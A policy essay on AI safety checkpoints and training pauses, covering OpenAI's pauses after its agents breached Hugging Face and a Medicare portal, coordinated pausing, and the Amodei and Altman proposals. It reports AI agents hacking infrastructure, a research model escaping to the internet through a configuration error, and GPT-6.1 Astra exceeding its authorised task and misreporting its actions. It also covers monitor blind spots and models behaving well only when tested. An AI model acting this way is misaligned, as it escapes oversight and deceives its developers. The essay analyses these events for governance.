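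The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone through a restricted preview and government testing before its public release on 9 July. Two days later, agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards in the version it was testing, to measure the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. If that is right, the model was far more dangerous inside the company than in public use.

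Testing a model for dangerous abilities gives it both the tools and a reason to use them, so more testing before release adds to the risk unless the developer can contain the model. A checkpoint could have prevented the 2026 breaches only if it had come before the agents got access to those tools and had required proof of containment.

Ordinary internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of employees had begun using. It failed in ways existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier failures with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of them. It judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored access. This staged internal release worked much like a canary release in software.

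OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California's AI safety law, SB 53, to require monitoring during training and testing. Such a rule would cover models that never reach the public.

### Two pauses, one release and one cancellation

Between July and October, OpenAI stopped and restarted its work several times. Many of these stops and restarts concerned Astra, its next leading model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

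| Date in 2026 | Decision | New information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 July | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Slower development and release of Astra | Early tests suggest it may have critical hacking abilities |
| 28 August | The largest training run restarts | New security requirements are in place |
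| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes to selected organisations first | Tests confirm its abilities, and OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September | Second pause, covering the most capable models | A research model gets limited internet access |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's October release is off | Tests show it exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions |
| 1 October | Training resumes | OpenAI has tested its defences and repaired the flaws it found |

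OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and testing continued while the largest runs stayed on hold. The White House hadn't ordered the delay to Astra. An official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

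On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that offered a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

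OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran there. If it ran 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. An attacker who tried eight different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would get past the model's own refusals about half the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

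GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the gap was only a few days, the staggered release probably mattered less than OpenAI's decision to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

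The second pause began 23 days after the largest training run restarted. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which the new security requirements were supposed to prevent. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. This test was a better checkpoint than a list of completed security measures because it checked whether the measures worked.

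The condition for restarting was still fairly loose. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

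Outsiders couldn't check the repairs before training resumed, because OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 22 days afterwards, on 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access to its internal systems.

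Because the announcement came late, a rival that had stopped training to match OpenAI's pause could have waited three weeks longer than necessary. It would then have had good reason not to match another pause.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which shows that a check at release can still be useful. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Customers want that persistence, but OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack lists it among the causes.

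Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Jain added that development inside the company should be safe too. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents suggest that the bar for giving an internal agent powerful tools should be at least as high.

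### What a developer can undo

Developers had advice on how to respond to such failures well before 2026. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) assumes that some dangerous models will pass pre-release tests. It describes five ways to limit a model after release: blocking certain users, capping how much anyone uses the model, removing features, forbidding risky uses, and shutting the model down. It divides the work into preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery.

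The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows why preparation matters. Anthropic was ordered to block certain users, the mildest of the five corrections, but it had no way to check nationality, so it shut the model down completely, which is the most severe correction.

An internal shutdown can be slow even when there are no paying customers to consider. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July, nine days after identifying the models as the attackers, it found another copy still running. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a released model is harder, because customers come to depend on it and rivals may keep selling theirs.

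Some of the damage was permanent. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody can be certain of recovering every copy of information that has left its systems. Training may also have changed the models. The agents that found a new way to exchange messages in July had been trained while an earlier channel was open. If they learned to cooperate during that training, closing the channel could not undo that learning. This may be one reason to retire a model instead of repairing the system around it.

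In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that learns of misuse from journalists and caps use for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical services. A hospital that relies on an AI model should therefore find out whether it would be exempt from such a cap. This is more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, because a task running through the API stops if OpenAI's monitor suspects that the model is exceeding its authority, whereas a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue. A hospital that has built Astra into its booking system needs another way to take bookings if a task stops.

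O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose developer controls access, which leaves out published weights.

### The gap between internal and public models

If the danger starts inside the company, delaying public release might even make things worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while GPT-5.6 was still under restriction, advises against such delays unless the developer also slows development and its own use of the model.

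The essay is mainly about an AI system that could seize power, either for its own goals or for a small group. A developer uses its best internal model to help build the next one. If the internal model has harmful goals, it can pass them to a more capable successor, and a check at public release may come too late to stop either model. Meanwhile, the public, governments and outside researchers have only weaker models to study and use in their defence.

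If a developer's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, delaying a release by three months while development continues at the same speed widens the gap to five months. If the developer also stops development for those three months, the gap stays at two. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra's release, on its own, widens the gap. OpenAI's second pause was better by this standard because it covered internal use as well as training.

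The essay criticises Anthropic for holding back Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February, and 15 weeks later the public got its first model of that class, Fable 5. At a median of seven weeks per leading model, the gap was about two generations.

Wider access also gives criminals a dangerous model. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear, because society learns from each release and more defenders can use the model. It also argues that Mythos poses little risk of a global catastrophe. That may be true, but a smaller attack can still be disastrous for a hospital. In the calculations by Landolt and colleagues, attackers who get Mythos Preview at the same time as defenders are ready three weeks before the patch.

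Another objection is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own AI research, which would shorten the time everyone has to prepare for the next model. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release.

The essay also warns that making developers liable for harm could delay public releases without restraining internal use, which it assumes doesn't cause direct harm. The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare contradict that assumption. California has since sued OpenAI over 80 alleged "loss of control" incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts hold developers liable for what their agents do during tests, developers would have a reason to be careful long before release.

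The 2026 incidents support controlling internal use more than they support early public release. If ChatGPT's controls make such attacks a hundred times rarer, customers would have seen very little of the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders learned about it from the victim's notice, OpenAI's records and the review by METR and Redwood, none of which required giving the research model to the public. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two evaluators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the Medicare breach in June.

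## Proposals for shared checkpoints, and Anthropic's delay of November 2026

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, no rival had to do the same, and none could tell when the pause had ended. A shared checkpoint would address both problems. Researchers had designed one in 2023, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed their own. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model, while Google released a new one.

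### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described the basic scheme in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers receive a warning and pause related work. Researchers then study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place. Work resumes only when the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

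Under this scheme, OpenAI would have warned the other developers on 20 July, when it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those developers would have stopped similar hacking tests until they could show that their own agents were contained. That might have exposed the similar breaches by Anthropic's models before Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause.

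| Version | Why a developer pauses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | It can ignore the pressure |
| Agreement | It has promised the other developers | The promise may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | The same legal risk, and everyone depends on one auditor |
| Legal duty | The law requires it to test and pause | The law binds only developers within its reach |

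Under competition law, rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Customers lose the better or cheaper product that one of them would have offered, and a good motive doesn't automatically make the agreement legal. The voluntary version avoids this risk because the developers don't agree on anything, and the last version avoids it because they have no choice. The two in between would probably need some government protection. An agreement on safety conditions that any developer can join should be easier to defend than one that fixes release dates.

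If every developer must stop when one model fails a test, a false alarm will stop them all. Suppose five developers each test a harmless model, and the test wrongly fails one harmless model in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. If developers stopped only when a model also failed a second, independent test with the same false alarm rate, the chance would drop to about 1%. But if each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, the model would fail both only 64% of the time. Developers could agree to a short pause when a model fails one test and a long pause only when it fails both.

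### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the idea had support inside the industry. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. The most detailed proposals came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Amodei also feared that within six to 12 months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

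Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei described some forms of the second as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. The legal difficulty is the competition-law problem discussed earlier.

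Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious fault can't make the company stop work.

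On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit developers. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. An agency could block the training or use of any model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

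The first principle would cover models like those that attacked Hugging Face before their release. The last two would add a waiting period and a checkpoint.

Anthropic had proposed an earlier framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August. Under this rule, if the 15 days run from discovery, it would have had to report the breach to the agency by 27 August, two weeks before it told Services Australia.

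Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before passing each capability threshold they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, they would mostly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

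| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How long it lasts | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Limits still to be agreed | Developers, with government support | Open | Embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord | No fixed trigger | Each company | Open | Outside auditors |
| Amodei, November: wait | A much stronger model is finished | The law, with an agency able to extend it | 60 to 90 days or more | Audits and embedded evaluators |
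| Amodei, November: matching safeguards | A model's safeguards fall short of its abilities | An agency | Until they are good enough | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman | A model reaches a capability threshold | Developers, by common standards | Until they demonstrate enough safeguards | Not settled |

The proposal in the last row has the largest gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

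### Measuring a threshold

A shared threshold needs a shared measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $n$ positions is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. The measure is attractive because it tends to fall smoothly as models improve, so developers could anticipate when they would reach a threshold. OpenAI has published its own figures over time.

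Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, according to Diario TI. One reason is that models cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model cuts a passage into 250 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, while another cuts it into 200 larger pieces and has a perplexity of 10. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity, because it needs $200\times\log_2 10\approx 664$ bits for the whole passage, while the first needs $250\times\log_2 8=750$. Developers could avoid this problem by counting bits per character on the same passages, provided that none of the models had seen them in training.

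A harder problem is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture the gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay just under the threshold and still use later training to make its model much better at hacking. The other evaluations would have to catch this. Outsiders can't yet check even the perplexity figures, because OpenAI calculates them on its internal code.

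Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. A rough public number could show which models need closer examination, much as a public screening test could have worked alongside the classified test under Executive Order 14409.

### A legal wait before a model builds its successor

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep people involved in AI development. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Researchers would use the time to study the new model before it helped build the next one, and an agency could extend the period. Amodei believes today's AI can't build its successor without people, but may soon be able to.

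An example with invented numbers shows how the control rod would work. Suppose a developer needs 180 days of research for each new model, and every new model doubles the speed of its research. During the waiting period, the developer must use older models. The first new model is ready on day 180 in every case, and the later ones are ready on the following days.

| Waiting period | Second model | Third model | Fourth model | Fifth model |
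|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 315 | 338 | 349 |
| 14 days | 277 | 329 | 359 | 377 |
| 60 days | 300 | 375 | 420 | 450 |
| 90 days | 315 | 405 | 450 | 495 |

Without a wait, the fifth model arrives 11 days after the fourth, which leaves little time to study either. A 90-day wait increases that gap to 45 days. At first the rule delays the developer by much less than the length of the wait, because the older model keeps working. The second model is 45 days late under a 90-day wait and a week late under a 14-day one.

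However, the rule doesn't stop the acceleration. With a 90-day wait, the fourth model is finished halfway through the third's waiting period, so researchers have to study two unfamiliar models at once. Research may not speed up this much, since training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher is. In that case, models would arrive further apart and a waiting period would be less necessary.

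Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how long it takes to discover a problem. The table compares the two breaches from the summer of 2026 with the slow harm in the first example of late evidence.

| Problem | Time until the developer knows | Is 14 days enough? | Is 60 days enough? | Is 90 days enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | About 55 days | No | Barely | Yes |
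| Slow harm to users | 125 days | No | No | No |

These times run from the start of the harm. If agents broke into a portal like Medicare's on the tenth day of a 60-day wait, the developer would find out on day 65, five days after the wait ended. Both breaches also happened during training and testing, so a wait that starts when training ends could have begun after the damage was done.

Even 90 days is too short for the slow harm to show. An agency could extend the wait, but it would need a reason, and with no reports of harm yet, it would probably let the period run out. The wait is better suited to faults that researchers can find by looking for them, such as a tendency to hide actions from a monitor. Researchers could still miss these faults for the whole period if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test and they can't examine its inner workings.

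Qi's argument that compulsory delays backfire was already doubtful, and it applies even less here, because safety work continues during the proposed wait and the wait doesn't by itself stop the developer from selling the model. Releasing the model to a limited group during the wait could even help, since outside users can find faults quickly, as they did with Fable 5.

Developers could still game the rule. One might declare a model finished too early, to start the waiting period, and then keep training it. An agency could respond by restarting the waiting period whenever further training makes the model much stronger. Another developer might improve its models in many small steps, so that none counts as much stronger than the one before. To prevent that, the agency could compare each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

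The exemption for safety work is harder to police. If a new model writes a better tool for monitoring agents, that is safety work, but the same tool may help researchers train more capable agents. The exemption has to be broad enough that developers can use their best model to find its own faults, but narrow enough that the wait still restrains them.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay in the same essay. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of text. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to a release, but Amodei announced a delay to pretraining. The releases that Anthropic has put on hold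 are separate from this delay.

| Anthropic's step | What can go on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves to January | Smaller-scale research | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and safety |
| General release of new frontier models stops | Sale of existing models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Staff get limited use of one frontier model | Testing of that model | After more testing and stronger controls |
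| New frontier models wait before capabilities research | Safety and security work | After 14 days |

Anthropic says it postponed pretraining to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

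These are sensible uses of the time, since securing the computers is much easier before the training run than during it. But the number of repaired weaknesses doesn't show how many remain, or whether any of the repaired ones would have let a thief reach the weights.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the shorter of the two periods that Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and he says this will make up for some of the lost time, but not most of it.

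Anthropic may also have been moving unusually fast before the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's claim that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. If so, the company could stop for six weeks and, in the other 46 weeks of the year, still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at last year's speed. A pause can therefore hurt the company and still leave the public with less time to prepare for each new model than before.

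The 14-day wait is an experiment, and much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. A short wait is understandable for a company acting alone, since its rivals can use their new models at once. But two weeks would have been too short to reveal the Medicare breach. The main value of the wait may be that Anthropic can learn whether it can keep safety work separate from capabilities research before a law requires it.

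### Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the last of four frontier models released since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claims it ranks first on an index of coding agents. By early December, OpenAI had also released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

Anthropic's delay was at best a partial success. It gave a hospital little extra time to protect its booking system, because other developers were still releasing stronger models. The delay may still help later if Anthropic's next model would have been more dangerous than its rivals', but the hospital can't rely on that.

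Neon's release doesn't show that Google rejected Anthropic's example. Amodei's essay came out 12 days after it, and Google had probably trained Neon well before November. The two companies' actions also aren't comparable, because Google released a finished model while Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next one. A fair comparison would require knowing when Google plans to start pretraining its next model and whether it changed that date.

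Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. It would have been hard to tell from that autumn's public releases alone which company was slowing down.

One case also can't show how much of an advantage the delay gives competitors. A six-week gap in pretraining may not affect the products customers use until months later, and by then faster methods or a failed training run could have changed which developer is ahead. If Anthropic falls behind in 2027, the delay will be only one possible reason.

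Amodei hopes restraint will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence of such a race. But OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, and when it later announced the arrangements, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord. A practice that makes recruitment easier may also spread more readily than one that requires giving up months of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic runs two races at once, since leading on safety also means pushing the others towards more powerful AI.

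### Who can check the dates

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The company's own documents are the only evidence for the plan and the delay. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to go ahead, so the delay could count as a success whether it ends in January or March.

One better piece of evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. It disclosed that Anthropic had recently put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the filing doesn't show whether the original date was realistic. If the computers or the data weren't going to be ready in November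 anyway, Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it appears.

Embedded evaluators could settle such questions by reading the training plan before the company announced anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He wants them to publish their main findings without the company editing their conclusions, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Anthropic has since let in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

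OpenAI's agreements of November divide the work among four organisations, as ITPro describes.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |
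| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |

This access goes well beyond testing a finished model. METR can look at the kind of training that OpenAI paused during the summer, and Apollo will see records of flagged behaviour and of how staff intervened. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings. None of the four assignments is specifically to confirm when OpenAI stops or restarts its work, so a rival couldn't rely on them for that.

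The scope of an evaluator's work matters as much as the evaluator's access. If a company chooses the period the evaluator examines, as OpenAI did for the summer's review, the evaluator can report everything it finds and still miss an incident like the Medicare breach.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of Alaga and Schuett's third version already exists. METR could compare the two companies' safeguards and say whether both meet the same standard. But neither company has promised to pause when the other's model fails. METR would also need permission to tell one company about a danger at the other without revealing trade secrets.

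Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards. A simple game shows why this matters. Suppose that each of two developers gains 10 if both pause and 0 if neither does. A developer that pauses alone loses 20, and one that carries on while the other pauses gains 5. If a developer thinks the other will pause with probability $x$, it should pause when

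$$10x-20(1-x)>5x,$$

that is, when $x$ is above 80%. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither will start one unless it is fairly sure of the other. Evaluators can provide that assurance even if they have no power to punish anyone.

If carrying on alone is worth 15 instead of 5, assurance isn't enough, because each developer would rather break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would pause. It would pause only if the expected penalty for breaking the agreement were above 5, so if evaluators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be above 10. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. That is right if the gain from racing ahead is large, but if the gain is smaller, trustworthy information might be enough.

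### Rivals abroad

A law that binds only American developers gives those elsewhere time to catch up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delays the second model by 45 days, about a quarter of a six-month lead. The delays add up, and the fifth model would be 146 days late, or four-fifths of that lead. A country can therefore keep a waiting period for a while without losing its lead, but to keep it for many generations, it also has to slow its rivals or reach an agreement with them.

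Amodei supports both maintaining export controls and continuing talks with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument depends on the United States actually having the lead when a precaution is needed, and nobody can measure the lead precisely. Stolen weights could also erase the lead overnight, which is a good reason for a developer to secure its weights before training, as Anthropic says it is doing.

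In September, Amodei listed several levels of international cooperation, from banning clearly dangerous uses and testing models jointly to limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad slowdown the hardest, because each side would need to verify that the other was complying. A country can test a model that another has released, but it can't see how the other's laboratories use it internally. An international waiting period would need inspectors inside those laboratories, and neither side is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon.

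### Regulators and the case for a ban

In remarks carried by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. Officials might misuse their power to stop a company, and large developers that can afford many lawyers might shape the rules to keep out competitors.

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 in June was unnecessary. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could also stop work inside a company, where outsiders might never learn how much harm a similar mistake had done. Amodei wants the agency to act only through a clear legal procedure. An extension of the waiting period could expire automatically unless the agency published a reason for renewing it, so that caution alone wouldn't extend a 90-day wait to a year.

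The size limits in Anthropic's June framework would exempt small companies at first. But large developers could still write rules that suit their own methods, and a growing company would be subject to those rules by the time it became a serious competitor. Agencies could reduce the problem by specifying the results a safeguard must achieve and letting each developer choose its method. Altman and Brockman likewise want standards to allow for different technical approaches.

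Regulators can also approve something they should have stopped. Amodei would therefore let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz supports both proposals. Liability gives a developer a reason to keep looking for faults after a waiting period ends, but that incentive is limited by how much the company can afford to pay.

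According to Johnson, Amodei considered two ways to enforce a slower pace. The government could limit the computing power available for AI research, or it could block models whose safeguards aren't good enough. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards developers for improving safety, and he suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is justified. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure, since an inspector can count computers more reliably than they can judge whether a model is aligned.

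Others want to stop the most powerful models altogether. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two sides disagree mostly about whether safeguards can keep up with models. If they can, a checkpoint delays a dangerous model until it is safe enough to use; otherwise, a checkpoint applied honestly would never let the model through and would in practice be a ban.
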